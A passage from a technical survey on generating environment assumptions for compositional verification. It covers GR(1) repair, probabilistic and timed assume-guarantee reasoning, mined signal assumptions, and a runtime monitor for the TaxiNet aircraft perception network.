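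Li, Dworkin and Seshia described such a procedure in *Mining Assumptions for Synthesis* (2011). The user supplies templates with gaps for variables. The tool fills in the gaps in every possible way, looks for a formula that the counterstrategy satisfies, and adds the negation of that formula as an assumption. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, read the candidates off the counterstrategy itself. They treat it as a graph and look for three kinds of pattern that hold on every run:

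| Every run of the counterstrategy… | Resulting assumption |
|---|---|
| eventually reaches a state where p holds | p never holds |
| eventually stays in states where p holds | p is false infinitely often |
| eventually has a step where p holds, followed by one where q holds | q never holds immediately after p |

The user chooses which variables may appear in p and q, and this choice affects how strict the assumption is. Suppose every run reaches a state where *clear* is high and *request* is low. If the user allows both variables, the method generates the assumption that this combination never occurs. If the user allows only *clear*, it generates the assumption that *clear* is never high, which is simpler but forbids more. For a given pattern and choice of variables, the method finds the weakest assumptions that exclude the counterstrategy.

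Their first example extends the one with requests and grants. It replaces *cancel* with *clear* and also requires the component to issue a valid grant infinitely often, which it cannot do while *clear* is high. The first counterstrategy keeps *request* and *clear* high forever. The assumption that *request* is low infinitely often excludes this counterstrategy, but the next one varies *request* and still keeps *clear* high.

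The tool then finds several combinations that each make the specification realizable. Two of them amount to forbidding *clear*, in one case only after the first step. Another requires *request* to be low infinitely often and, whenever it is low, *clear* to be low at that step and the next. The user has to decide which combination describes the actual environment.

In another example, a lift serves three floors and may move up only when someone is pressing a button. If the designer also requires the lift to visit every floor infinitely often, the environment can prevent this by never pressing a button. The tool generated three candidate assumptions from this counterstrategy. One contradicted the existing assumptions. The other two worked, and they were that someone presses a button infinitely often, or that someone presses a button after every step without a request. The first is weaker and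 more plausible.

Alur and colleagues also took a working specification of the AMBA bus, which connects parts of a chip, and deleted the assumption that the signal HREADY is high infinitely often. Their tool recovered the assumption from a five-state counterstrategy after generating five candidates. However, they allowed only HREADY to appear in the fairness candidates, so the tool did not have to identify the relevant signal.

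The search stops at a depth set by the user, so it may miss a repair. *Pattern-Based Refinement of Assume-Guarantee Specifications in Reactive Synthesis*, by Alur, Moarref and Topcu, uses patterns of this kind to refine both the assumptions and the guarantees of interacting components.

### Ranking assumptions that implication cannot compare

A tool that builds a repair step by step may add an assumption that is insufficient, then another that would have been sufficient on its own, leaving the first one unnecessary. On the AMBA specification, for example, one repair combined the HREADY assumption with an unnecessary restriction involving four other signals. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2019) addresses this by searching for minimal repairs, in which every assumption is necessary.

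There may still be many minimal repairs, and implication often cannot rank them. *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (2018), by the same researchers, measures each formula's weakness numerically using Hausdorff dimension, which describes the size of a set of infinite sequences.

For simple conditions on each step, we can compare assumptions by counting the signal values they allow. Suppose the environment controls two signals, a and b, which have four combinations of values. The assumption "a is always low" allows two combinations per step, and "at every step, at least one signal is high" allows three. Neither implies the other. Over k steps, the first allows 2^k of the 4^k possible sequences and the second allows 3^k. Their dimensions are log 2 / log 4 = 0.5 and log 3 / log 4 ≈ 0.79, so the second counts as weaker.

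Counting finite sequences does not help with fairness, because a condition such as "a is high infinitely often" excludes no finite sequence. A measure for GR(1) therefore has to treat fairness conditions more carefully.

The researchers built their measure into two existing repair procedures, where it can rank the candidates. But it treats all sequences alike, whereas an engineer cares about the ones the actual environment produces. If both signals are usually low in practice, "at least one signal is high" is the worse assumption despite its higher score.

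### Adequately permissive assumptions

In distributed synthesis, engineers need assumptions before any of the components exist, and the assumption computed for one component becomes part of the specification of another. If it excludes a harmless behaviour, the other component may become impossible to build. Anand, Mallik and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis*, therefore look for assumptions that meet three requirements:

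- Sufficient: the component can win from every state in the cooperative region.
- Implementable: the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the component does.
- Permissive: every run that satisfies the specification also satisfies the assumption.

Anand and colleagues illustrate permissiveness with a game in which the component's objective is that play eventually remains within two states, v1 and v2, and the environment's objective is that play eventually remains in v1. One sufficient assumption is that the environment, if it visits v1 infinitely often, moves on to v2 infinitely often. But this rules out the environment's own objective, although staying in v1 would satisfy both sides. A better assumption is that the environment eventually stops making the move that leads out of the two states. According to them, the earlier method of forbidden and fair moves produces the stricter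 assumption and cannot express the better one.

They build their assumptions from a few templates:

- Safety: the environment never makes a certain move.
- Co-liveness: it makes a certain move only finitely often.
- Live group: if it is infinitely often in a position to make one of a group of moves, it makes at least one of them infinitely often.
- Conditional live group: the same, but only if the game visits certain other states infinitely often.

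A live group is a weaker assumption than a set of fair moves. If two moves both lead to the target, a live group allows the environment to always use the same one, whereas treating both moves as fair would require it to use both.

The algorithm finds the live groups for a target by working backwards. It collects all the states from which the component can force its way to the target alone, then adds the environment states that have a move into this region. In these added states the component depends on the environment to make such a move, and these moves form one live group. It repeats this with the enlarged region until the region stops growing. Environment states from which every move leads towards the target get no condition, because a condition there could exclude harmless runs.

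General omega-regular objectives require parity games, in which every state has a number and the component wins if the highest number that occurs infinitely often is even. There may be several ways to win. With the numbers 0, 1 and 2, for example, the component wins if play visits 1 only finitely often or visits 2 infinitely often. Co-liveness conditions cover numbers that play must eventually avoid, and conditional live groups cover numbers that may recur forever only if a higher even number does too. The safety part of the assumption forbids moves that leave the cooperative region, as in the work of Chatterjee and colleagues.

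For a game with n states, the algorithm takes O(n²) time for safety objectives and O(n⁴) for parity objectives. It avoids the NP-hard problem because it does not minimise the number of conditions. But n can be enormous, since translating an LTL specification into a parity game can cause a doubly exponential increase in size.

Anand and colleagues compared their tool, SImPA, with GIST, a tool for the earlier method, on 230 parity games from a synthesis competition:

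| | SImPA | GIST |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time, counting a timeout as one hour | 64.8 s | 1,079.0 s |
| Timeouts | 0 | 59 |
| No sufficient assumption found | 0 | 20 |

SImPA was faster on every game. The original GIST was no longer available, so the comparison used a reimplementation, which may not perform like the original. GIST's 20 failures, however, come from a limit of its method. Forbidden and fair moves cannot express that a move is taken "only finitely often", and some games have no sufficient assumption without that condition.

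Another test used a standard example in which an arbiter grants a shared resource to two clients. No arbiter can satisfy the specification if the clients can do anything. The usual assumption, written by hand, requires a client to keep requesting until it gets the resource, to release the resource eventually, and not to request it again until the arbiter has withdrawn the grant. SImPA took 0.01 seconds to find a similar but less restrictive assumption, which requires the clients to make a helpful move eventually and leaves them free until then. GIST took 6.44 seconds, and its assumption excluded some runs in which the arbiter succeeds. An assumption made of fairness conditions on individual moves cannot avoid this here, because the clients have several ways to help and need only use one.

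## Assumptions about probabilities, timing and continuous signals

An environment satisfies the assumptions described so far only if all of its runs do. Many real environments cannot meet that standard. For example, a network sometimes loses a message, so the assumption that it never does is false, but an assumption that allows any number of losses is usually too weak to prove anything. The proof needs an assumption that limits how often such failures occur.

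### A safety property with a probability

*Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2010) uses assumptions of the form ⟨A⟩≥a, which mean that an ordinary safety property A holds with probability at least a.

Each component is modelled as a probabilistic automaton, an LTS in which a transition leads to a probability distribution over states instead of a single state. An adversary is a rule that makes the choices left open, such as which action comes next, and it may use the whole history of the run. A component satisfies ⟨A⟩≥a if A has probability at least a under every adversary.

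With P as the required property and p as its required probability, the two-premise rule becomes:

1. ⟨A⟩≥a M1 ⟨P⟩≥p
2. ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩≥a

Conclusion: ⟨true⟩ M1 || M2 ⟨P⟩≥p

Premise 1 means that every adversary of M1 that gives A a probability of at least a also gives P a probability of at least p. (Kwiatkowska and colleagues number the components the other way round.)

In the example, M1 is a device and M2 is a controller that powers it down. When the controller detects a problem, it should send *warn* and then *shutdown*, but with probability 0.2 it skips the warning. The device always shuts down correctly if it receives the warning, but fails with probability 0.1 if it doesn't. The system therefore fails with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the property "the device never fails" holds with probability 0.98.

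To prove this one component at a time, let A be "*warn* comes before *shutdown*" and let a be 0.8. The controller satisfies this assumption, so premise 2 holds. For premise 1, let s be the probability that the device receives *shutdown* without a warning. The device fails with probability 0.1 × s, which is at most 0.02 because the assumption requires s ≤ 0.2.

The last step is a small linear program that maximises 0.1 × s subject to s ≤ 0.2. Kwiatkowska and colleagues check premise 1 in this way for any component. They use a linear programming solver to look for an adversary that satisfies the assumption but violates the guarantee. The solver finds one, if one exists, in time polynomial in the size of M1 combined with the automata for A and P.

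They tested the rule and some variants on two protocols, with assumptions written by hand. In the consensus protocol, processes use random coin tosses to reach agreement, and an error means they have not decided by a given round. In Zeroconf, a new device picks a network address, and an error means the address is already in use or the device is not ready in time.

| Model | States in the whole system | Whole system (seconds) | Compositional (seconds) | Error probability | Compositional bound |
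|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus, 3 processes, 3 rounds | 1,418,545 | 18,971 | 29.6 | 0.229092 | 0.229092 |
| Consensus, 3 processes, 4 rounds | 2,028,200,209 | out of memory | 471.9 | – | 0.000623 |
| Zeroconf, 8 probes | 1,892,952 | 592.2 | 107.6 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Zeroconf, 2 probes, time limit 10 | 665,567 | 46.3 | 89.0 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The two consensus models also use different settings for the shared coin. The bound for Zeroconf with eight probes is correct but over 9,000 times higher than the true error probability. In the last row, solving the linear program took longer than checking the whole system.

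### Learning the automaton and the threshold

Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, in *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning*, generate these assumptions by using L* to supply candidates for the automaton A. For a given A, linear programming can find the lowest threshold a that makes premise 1 true. In the device example, the guarantee is 0.9 + 0.1 × a, so a required probability of 0.98 needs a threshold of 0.8. A probabilistic model checker can then determine whether M2 reaches that threshold.

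*Automated Learning of Probabilistic Assumptions for Compositional Reasoning*, by Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, shows two assumptions for the device and controller, a failed one that L* proposed and one that worked. The first forbids *shutdown* altogether and must hold with probability at least 0.8. It holds with probability 0, because the controller always sends *shutdown* after it detects a problem. The second forbids *shutdown* only when no warning has come first.

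Counterexamples are more complicated for probabilistic properties. A single run can refute "an error never occurs", but refuting "an error occurs with probability at most 0.02" takes a set of failing runs whose probabilities add up to more than 0.02. The teacher has to turn such sets into individual traces for L*.

There may also be no assumption to find, because the rule is incomplete. For example, a transmitter picks one of two radio channels at random when it performs *start*. The environment then jams one channel, with *jam1* or *jam2*, and the transmitter loses its message if it picked that channel. If the environment chooses by tossing its own fair coin, the message gets through with probability 1/2.

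The rule cannot prove that the message gets through with any positive probability. In premise 1, the adversary decides which channel to jam and can see which one the transmitter picked, so it can jam that channel every time. Since the transmitter picks each channel half the time, this adversary performs *jam1* and *jam2* half the time each. It satisfies every assumption of the form ⟨A⟩≥a that the real environment satisfies, yet no message gets through. Such assumptions specify how often the environment jams each channel, but not that it chooses independently of the transmitter.

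Kwiatkowska and colleagues give a separate rule that preserves independence between components with no actions in common. If one component ensures P1 with probability p1 and the other ensures P2 with probability p2, then at least one of P1 and P2 holds with probability at least p1 + p2 − p1 × p2. They used this rule for the coin tosses in the consensus protocol, where their bounds were exact. The rule does not apply to the transmitter, because it shares its actions with the jammer.

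When L* finds no suitable assumption, Feng and colleagues' tool returns lower and upper bounds on the probability of P. For the transmitter, the lower bound would be 0.

### Assumptions that are probabilistic systems

Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012), in *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems*, obtain a complete rule by using a probabilistic transition system as the assumption A. M2 satisfies A if A "strongly simulates" it, which means that whenever M2 can perform an action that leads to some distribution over states, A can perform the same action with a matching distribution. Two distributions match if we can divide up their probabilities and pair the pieces so that, in every pair, A's state can again match M2's state.

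The property P takes the same form, so premise 1 requires P to simulate M1 || A. The rule is complete because M2 itself can always serve as the assumption. For the transmitter, the assumption can include the jammer's own coin, which keeps the two choices independent.

The tool looks for a smaller assumption by merging and splitting states of M2, as Bobaru and colleagues do for systems without probabilities. Here, though, each counterexample is a tree with a branch for each random outcome. If M2 has n states, the tool needs at most n − 1 refinements.

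The next table shows selected results, with limits of two hours and 2 GB of memory:

| System | States in the whole system | States in the largest assumption | Compositional (seconds) | Whole system (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars rover arbiter, 3 users | about 16,000 | 7 | 2.6 | 193.8 |
| Mars rover arbiter, 4 users | about 120,000 | 11 | 15.0 | over limit |
| Sensor network, 2 sensors | 7,860 | 3 | 79.5 | about 4,700 |
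| Client-server, 7 clients, one unreliable | 186 | 56 | 37.7 | 0.8 |
| Client-server, 4 clients, all unreliable | 960 | – | over limit | about 1,800 |

The method does badly on the client-server systems, where a component on its own can have many more states than the whole system. With seven clients, for example, M2 has 3,645 states and the whole system has 186. For each system, Komuravelli and colleagues tried several orders of the components and reported the best.

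L* does not carry over easily to assumptions of this kind. Komuravelli, Păsăreanu and Clarke (2012) explain in *Learning Probabilistic Systems from Tree Samples* that a learner would have to guess the probabilities in the tree to ask a membership query. Their learner therefore uses only equivalence queries. They prove that the learning problem is undecidable in general, but one version of their algorithm always terminates if every counterexample taken from the target system is an actual execution of that system. Simulation checks produce such counterexamples.

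*Learning-based Compositional Verification for Synchronous Probabilistic Systems* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2011) instead restricts the models to Markov chains, which have no nondeterministic choices.

### Is there a weakest probabilistic assumption?

The device's failure probability is exactly one tenth of the probability of an unwarned *shutdown*, so an environment is safe if and only if *warn* comes before *shutdown* with probability at least 0.8. Feng and colleagues use "weakest possible assumption" more narrowly, to mean the lowest threshold that works with a given A, and they warn against confusing this with the weakest assumption defined earlier.

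A slightly different device shows how the general answer can change. Suppose the environment sends it exactly one command. The command *soft* never causes a failure, *hard* causes one with probability 0.1, and *cut* with probability 0.5. Failures may occur with probability at most 0.05. If h and c are the probabilities of *hard* and *cut*, the exact condition is

0.1 × h + 0.5 × c ≤ 0.05

Bounding the two commands separately gives many sufficient assumptions, such as h ≤ 0.5 and c = 0, or h ≤ 0.25 and c ≤ 0.05. Neither is weaker than the other. No finite list of assumptions of the form ⟨A⟩≥a expresses the exact condition, because A either allows a command or forbids it, and cannot give *cut* five times the weight of *hard*. A later version of the framework also allows assumptions about expected total costs. This device has a weakest assumption in that class, namely that the expected cost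 is at most 0.05 when *hard* costs 0.1 and *cut* costs 0.5.

Even a condition on the probabilities of traces cannot be the transmitter's weakest assumption. Suppose two jammers leave their choice of channel open instead of tossing a coin. One commits to a channel as it performs *start*, and the other decides afterwards. On their own, they can produce exactly the same probabilities for every trace. But the first must commit before it can know which channel the transmitter picked, so the message gets through half the time. An adversary can make the second jam the transmitter's channel every time. If the message must get through with probability 1/2, only the first jammer is safe, but any condition on the probabilities of traces would allow both or neither.

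This result depends on adversaries that see the transmitter's hidden choice, which is the standard but pessimistic definition. For the same reason, researchers cannot simply replace sets of traces with sets of probability distributions over traces. Feng and colleagues note that composing components does not preserve inclusion between such sets.

Simulation distinguishes the two jammers, but it does not guarantee a unique weakest assumption either, even without probabilities. Suppose M1 performs *x* and then either *a* or *b*. The specification P requires the system to commit to *a* or *b* as it performs *x*. An environment that offers only *a* is acceptable, and so is one that offers only *b*. A weakest assumption would have to simulate both, so it would offer both actions at once. The system could then still perform either action after *x*, which P does not allow.

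### Probabilities that nobody knows exactly

The values 0.2 and 0.1 in the device example would normally be estimates. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) extends the rules to models whose probabilities are polynomials in unknown parameters. Each premise must then hold for all parameter values in a given region.

Suppose the controller skips the warning with probability q between 0.1 and 0.3, and an unwarned device fails with probability r between 0.05 and 0.1. The controller then satisfies A with probability at least 0.7, and the system fails with probability at most 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03.

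Checking a whole region of parameter values is hard. Even deciding whether some values meet a bound is NP-hard, whereas the corresponding check with known probabilities takes polynomial time. Mertens and colleagues therefore also give a rule for proving, from the components alone, that the result only increases or only decreases as a parameter grows. Here the failure probability, q × r, rises with both parameters, so checking their largest values is enough.

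The bound can be loose when several components share parameters. Suppose q = w and r = 0.1 × (1 − w), with w between 0 and 1. The true failure probability is at most 0.025, reached at w = 0.5. But a single threshold for the whole range of w has to allow for w = 1, where the controller never warns, and premise 1 has to allow for w = 0, where the device is least reliable. The resulting bound is 0.1, though dividing the range into smaller regions would tighten it.

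*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) also covers models in which each step has a set of possible distributions, such as all those that give an outcome a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. An opponent called "nature" picks one at every step. The rules remain sound if these sets are convex and nature can remember the past. They do not carry over directly if nature must fix its choices once and for all, or if a tool simplifies the composed system by multiplying intervals.

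Multiplying intervals again fails to capture independence. Suppose two components each choose *left* with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If they choose independently, they agree with probability at most 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Multiplying the intervals gives each of the four combinations a probability between 0.16 and 0.36. These intervals allow the components to agree with probability 0.68, which is impossible if they choose independently.

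For parametric models, the 2026 paper also extends the simulation approach of Komuravelli and colleagues, which again gives complete rules.

### Clocks

When timing matters, the usual model is a timed automaton, a finite automaton with clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition can require that a clock satisfy a condition, such as x ≤ 5, and can reset clocks to zero.

Suppose a component sends *request* and fails unless *reply* arrives within five seconds. Its weakest assumption needs one clock, x. A *request* resets x, and a *reply* must follow before x exceeds 5.

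An environment that does nothing satisfies every safety assumption in the earlier sections, but it violates the assumption that it will act within five seconds. Time advances for all components together, and no component can block it the way it can block a shared action. *Compositional Verification for Timed Systems Based on Automatic Invariant Generation* (2015) attributes the inherent difficulty of compositional reasoning about timed systems to this shared time.

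One way to avoid clocks is to add an action *tick* that marks each unit of time, so that ordinary L* applies. But the assumption has to count the ticks, so a five-second limit with a tick every millisecond needs about 5,000 states. With three actions, L* could then need on the order of 75 million membership queries.

A learner that uses clocks needs far fewer states, but it has to discover the clock conditions and resets, which do not appear in traces. Suppose a *ping* may occur between *request* and *reply*. The learner can query a trace with a *request* at time 0, a *ping* at 3 and a *reply* at 6. If this trace is unsafe, the *ping* does not extend the deadline. If it is safe, the *ping* may have reset the clock or removed the deadline, and the learner needs queries with other delays to find out. With k clocks, each transition may reset any of 2^k sets of clocks.

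Researchers first developed algorithms for learning timed automata with one clock, and *Learning Deterministic Multi-Clock Timed Automata* (2024) covers automata with several. Chen, Su and colleagues use learning to generate assumptions in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification of Timed Automata*. *Compositional Automata Learning of Timed Synchronous Systems* (2026) presents a related method for learning models of components when the learner can only interact with the whole system.

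The weakest assumption may also be impossible to express as a deterministic timed automaton. For example, a timed version of the earlier countdown component fails if *stop* arrives exactly one second after a 1 that started a countdown. The environment must track the time of every 1 in the last second. Any number of 1s may arrive in that second, so no fixed number of clocks is enough. The version without clocks needed 2^n states, which is still a finite number.

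### Mining assumptions from simulations

Software that controls a physical process receives signals that vary continuously, such as a speed or a temperature. Engineers often have a simulator for such a system but no finite automaton. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic, 2020) treats the search for an assumption as a classification problem. An input signal is "good" if the resulting output meets the requirement and "bad" otherwise. The algorithm uses labelled examples to learn a formula that separates the two groups.

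The formula is in signal temporal logic (STL), which can express conditions such as "for the next ten seconds, u stays below 1". The algorithm learns both the structure of the formula and its numerical constants. Mohammadinejad and colleagues hypothesize that a compact formula can cover a large part of the good inputs, but they don't expect it to cover all of them.

A leaking tank shows what such a formula can miss. Water flows in at rate u and leaks out at a rate equal to the level x, so dx/dt = u − x. The tank starts empty, and x must never exceed 1. Suppose every simulation in the training data has a single pulse of inflow at rate 2. The level reaches 1 after ln 2 ≈ 0.69 seconds, so the formula "u never stays at 2 for longer than 0.69 seconds" classifies every example correctly.

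But two pulses of 0.6 seconds, 0.1 seconds apart, also satisfy this formula, and they raise the level to about 1.35. The mined assumption is therefore unsound, even though it was correct on all the data. The exact condition depends on the whole history of the inflow, with older inflow counting for less. Four states were enough to track the remaining allowance in the program with repeated readings, but here the allowance is a real number.

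Further random tests can support a mined assumption without proving it. If a system meets the requirement on 1,000 random inputs that satisfy the assumption, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of such inputs. This figure applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the tests, and a real environment may produce double pulses far more often than the tests do.

A proof has to cover every signal that the assumption allows. For the tank, the proof for the assumption "u never exceeds 1" is short. When x reaches 1, the inflow is no greater than the leak, so the level cannot rise. If a verifier finds a violation, the violating signal can serve as a new training example, just as a failed check by Oracle 1 gives L* a counterexample. If only a simulator is available, premise 1 can be tested but not proved.

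Control engineers often base such proofs on a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that decreases as a system settles. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) shows how to combine such proofs for connected components. If the level of our tank determines the inflow of a second, identical tank, the guarantee x ≤ 1 for the first discharges the assumption u ≤ 1 for the second. The framework does not generate the assumptions, and the paper leaves practical tools to future work.

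However, the proof for the tank suggests finding an assumption by looking for the largest inflow that cannot push the level past its limit. Like a loop invariant, the result is a sufficient condition that may not be the weakest. For example, the bound u ≤ 1 rules out a single 0.6-second pulse that the tank can absorb.

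## A weakest assumption for a neural network that perceives

In many autonomous vehicles, the neural network that interprets camera images is the part nobody can model. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, by Păsăreanu, Mangal, Gopinath and Yu, computes a weakest assumption for such a network. This assumption restricts the sequence of the network's outputs, unlike the preimages described earlier, which restrict a network's inputs. It describes every network that would keep the vehicle safe, and computing it does not require the network.

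### The taxiing system

The vehicle is an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses each camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading relative to the line. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and keep its heading within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

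The researchers split this system in two. M1 consists of the controller and the aircraft's dynamics, which they model as LTSs. M2 consists of the camera and the network, which they do not model. At each step, M1 sends the aircraft's true state to M2, which returns an estimate, so the interface alphabet contains true states and estimates.

In the simplest version, each measurement has three intervals:

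| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the line | −8 to −2.7 m | −2.7 to 2.7 m | 2.7 to 8 m |
| Heading | −35 to −11.67° | −11.67 to 11.66° | 11.66 to 35° |

This gives nine possible states, such as "right of the line, heading left". M1 accepts any of the nine as an estimate, whatever the true state is, which allows for the worst possible network. The researchers first checked M1 with perfect estimates and found no violation. Any violation in the model therefore involves a wrong estimate.

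### Errors that the network cannot refuse

The 2002 construction assumes that the environment can refuse any visible action, but a camera cannot refuse the true state. Suppose the property forbids an action *off taxiway*, which M1 performs when the aircraft has left the taxiway. The 2002 construction would return the assumption that M2 never takes part in this action, but a camera cannot keep the aircraft on the taxiway by refusing the action.

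The 2023 version propagates errors backwards over announcements of true states as well as over τ steps. The state before *off taxiway* therefore becomes the error state π, and the assumption forbids the estimate that led to it.

The change makes no difference in the published taxiing model, because that model encodes violations as internal steps of the dynamics, and the original rule already traces those steps back to an estimate. The change matters in models where a violation appears in the announced state.

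### The assumption over estimates

An aircraft in operation does not know its true state, so it needs the network to estimate it. The researchers therefore also compute an assumption over these estimates alone, which a monitor can check while the aircraft is moving.

The nine estimates fall into three groups, according to the controller's response:

- It goes straight if the estimate is "middle, heading straight", "left, heading right" or "right, heading left".
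- It turns right if the estimate is "left, heading straight", "left, heading left" or "middle, heading left".
- It turns left if the estimate is "right, heading straight", "right, heading right" or "middle, heading right".

The assumption has seven states. In the table below, the last three columns give the next state after an estimate from each group:

| State | True state of the aircraft | Go straight | Turn right | Turn left |
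|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial) | middle, heading straight | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | right, heading right | forbidden | forbidden | 2 |
| 2 | right, heading straight | 2 | forbidden | 3 |
| 3 | middle, heading left | 4 | 0 | forbidden |
| 4 | left, heading left | forbidden | 5 | forbidden |
| 5 | left, heading straight | 5 | 6 | forbidden |
| 6 | middle, heading right | 1 | forbidden | 0 |

In state 1, for example, going straight would take the aircraft off the taxiway and turning right would turn it too far, so the network must give an estimate that leads to a left turn.

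A network that always outputs "middle, heading straight" satisfies this assumption without using the camera image, because state 0 then always leads back to itself. This is possible because, in the model, the aircraft starts on the line and only the controller's commands can move it away.

### Adding the true states

The assumption over estimates alone has a smaller alphabet than the assumption over both true states and estimates, so one would expect it to reject some harmless behaviour that the other allows.

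In this model, the aircraft's starting state is known and its dynamics are deterministic, so the estimates determine the commands, and the commands determine the true state. Each state in the table therefore corresponds to exactly one true state, and the monitor is in effect tracking the aircraft by dead reckoning.

This stops working if the start is uncertain. Suppose the aircraft heads straight at first but may be to the left, in the middle or to the right of the line. A left turn is unsafe on the left and a right turn is unsafe on the right, so an assumption defined only over the network's estimates forbids both turns forever. If the aircraft starts on the left and the network correctly reports its state, the controller tries to turn right, but the monitor stops the aircraft even though the turn is safe. An assumption that included the true states would allow the turn.

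### A specification for single images

The assumption over both true states and estimates is useful before deployment, when engineers have images labelled with the true state. The researchers extract "local specifications" from it, which define the estimates the network may output for a given true state, regardless of what happened earlier.

They start from the automaton before the removal of its error state. One of its states, Q3, comes right after the announcement "right, heading right". Six of the nine estimates lead from Q3 to the error state, and the other three are safe. In metres and degrees, the resulting specification applies when the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 metres to the right of the line and heading 11.66 to 35 degrees to the right. The network must then report one of the following:

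- a distance between −2.7 and 2.7 metres and a heading between 11.66 and 35 degrees;
- a distance between 2.7 and 8 metres and a heading between −11.67 and 11.66 degrees;
- a distance between 2.7 and 8 metres and a heading between 11.66 and 35 degrees.

Only the last answer is correct, but all three make the controller turn left, which is the only safe command.

If M2 meets all the local specifications, it also satisfies the assumption, but the converse is false. For example, the network that always answers "middle, heading straight" breaks the specification above but satisfies the assumption, because the aircraft never drifts to the right.

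Local specifications are easier to use than the assumption, since a tester can check them on single images instead of sequences. They are also less strict than the usual test of whether the estimate is correct. According to the study, the industry partner uses them to help work out requirements for the network. The researchers also suggest training networks against them but did not try it.

### Finer intervals

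The researchers repeated the construction with more intervals for the distance, keeping three for the heading:

| Distance intervals | Possible estimates | States in M1 | States in the assumption | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 15 | 261 | 13 | 0.126 |
| 7 | 21 | 495 | 19 | 0.098 |
| 15 | 45 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.143 |
| 31 | 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.397 |
| 51 | 153 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.919 |
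| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.529 |

The assumption grows linearly and always has two states fewer than there are possible estimates. This fits the dead-reckoning explanation, in which the assumption has one state for every true state the aircraft can reach. The aircraft can never be at the left edge while heading right, or at the right edge while heading left, because it would have to come from outside the taxiway, so two true states are unreachable. M1 grows quadratically because it stores the true state and the latest estimate together.

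A 301-state monitor takes little compute to run, but these figures are weak evidence about richer models because only one variable becomes finer. If the model also tracked speed in ten intervals, the number of true states could grow tenfold and the number of states in M1 a hundredfold. The running time already rises from 3 to 82 seconds in the last step. With random dynamics or an uncertain start, the subset construction would also have to track sets of true states, and there can be exponentially many such sets.

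### How often the monitor stops the aircraft

The monitor would be useless if it stopped the aircraft all the time. To estimate how often it would stop the aircraft, the researchers replaced the camera and network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true state. They had developed this technique in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They obtained the probabilities by running the network on 11,108 images. The network's average error on these images was 1.185 metres for distance and 7.86 degrees for heading, according to the slides of Păsăreanu's 2023 talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*.

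The researchers then used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, to compute the probability that each of two versions of the network violates the assumption within a given number of steps. For both, the probability tends to 1 as the number of steps grows, but it rises much more slowly for the more accurate version.

The limit of 1 is expected, because a network that can always make a fatal mistake within the next few steps, with a probability that never falls below some fixed level, will eventually make one. How soon this happens matters more, and we can calculate it from the error rates that the paper's appendix lists for one network. The monitor stops the aircraft within two estimates in about 8% of runs, and within ten estimates in about half.

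The local specifications allow many incorrect state reports. When the aircraft is on the right and heading right, this network reports the correct state only 31% of the time but meets the specification 74% of the time.

In this model the monitor always knows the true state, so it stops the aircraft only when the next command would cause a failure. The probability of a violation, which the researchers present as a measure of the monitor's restrictiveness, is therefore also the probability that the aircraft would fail without a monitor. A network that triggers the monitor in half of all runs needs to be replaced, and loosening the monitor would not help.

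These figures also depend on the images. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found that TaxiNet classified the heading correctly for 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. A single table of probabilities would be inaccurate for both, so they build a separate table for each lighting condition and combine the results for a journey that passes through several.

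Their method can also work backwards, from an acceptable failure probability to the weakest precondition on the starting state. In the 2023 model, an aircraft that starts on the line fails within two estimates with probability 0.077, and one that starts on the right, heading right, fails with probability 0.347. If these are the only two starting states, keeping the failure probability below 0.1 requires that the aircraft start in the second with a probability of at most about 0.085. Watson and colleagues point out that a contract for the network cannot provide such figures, because it gives no measure of how unsafe the system is when the network breaks it.

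### What the safety claim depends on

The researchers promise strong guarantees, meaning guarantees without probabilities, but they never prove premise 2, ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩, for the actual camera and network, and they consider such a proof infeasible. Instead, they change M2 by adding a monitor that blocks every forbidden estimate. The network and monitor together satisfy A by construction, however bad the network is. PRISM confirmed that the monitored system never violates the safety properties, but it used the same model of M1 as the original proof, so this mainly checks that the tools give consistent results.

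The guarantee therefore depends on what happens when the monitor blocks an estimate. According to Păsăreanu's slides, the system goes to a "safe fail state". In the PRISM model, the system can never leave this state, and the aircraft counts as safe forever. The model does not include braking.

This gap matters because, based on the error rates in the appendix, 98% of the stops within the first two estimates happen in state 1, when the aircraft is already on the right and heading further right. In the model, one more step straight ahead would take it off the taxiway. To stop safely, the aircraft must halt in less than the distance it normally covers between two estimates. That may be realistic at taxiing speed, but a landing aircraft or a car on a motorway has no comparable safe fallback.

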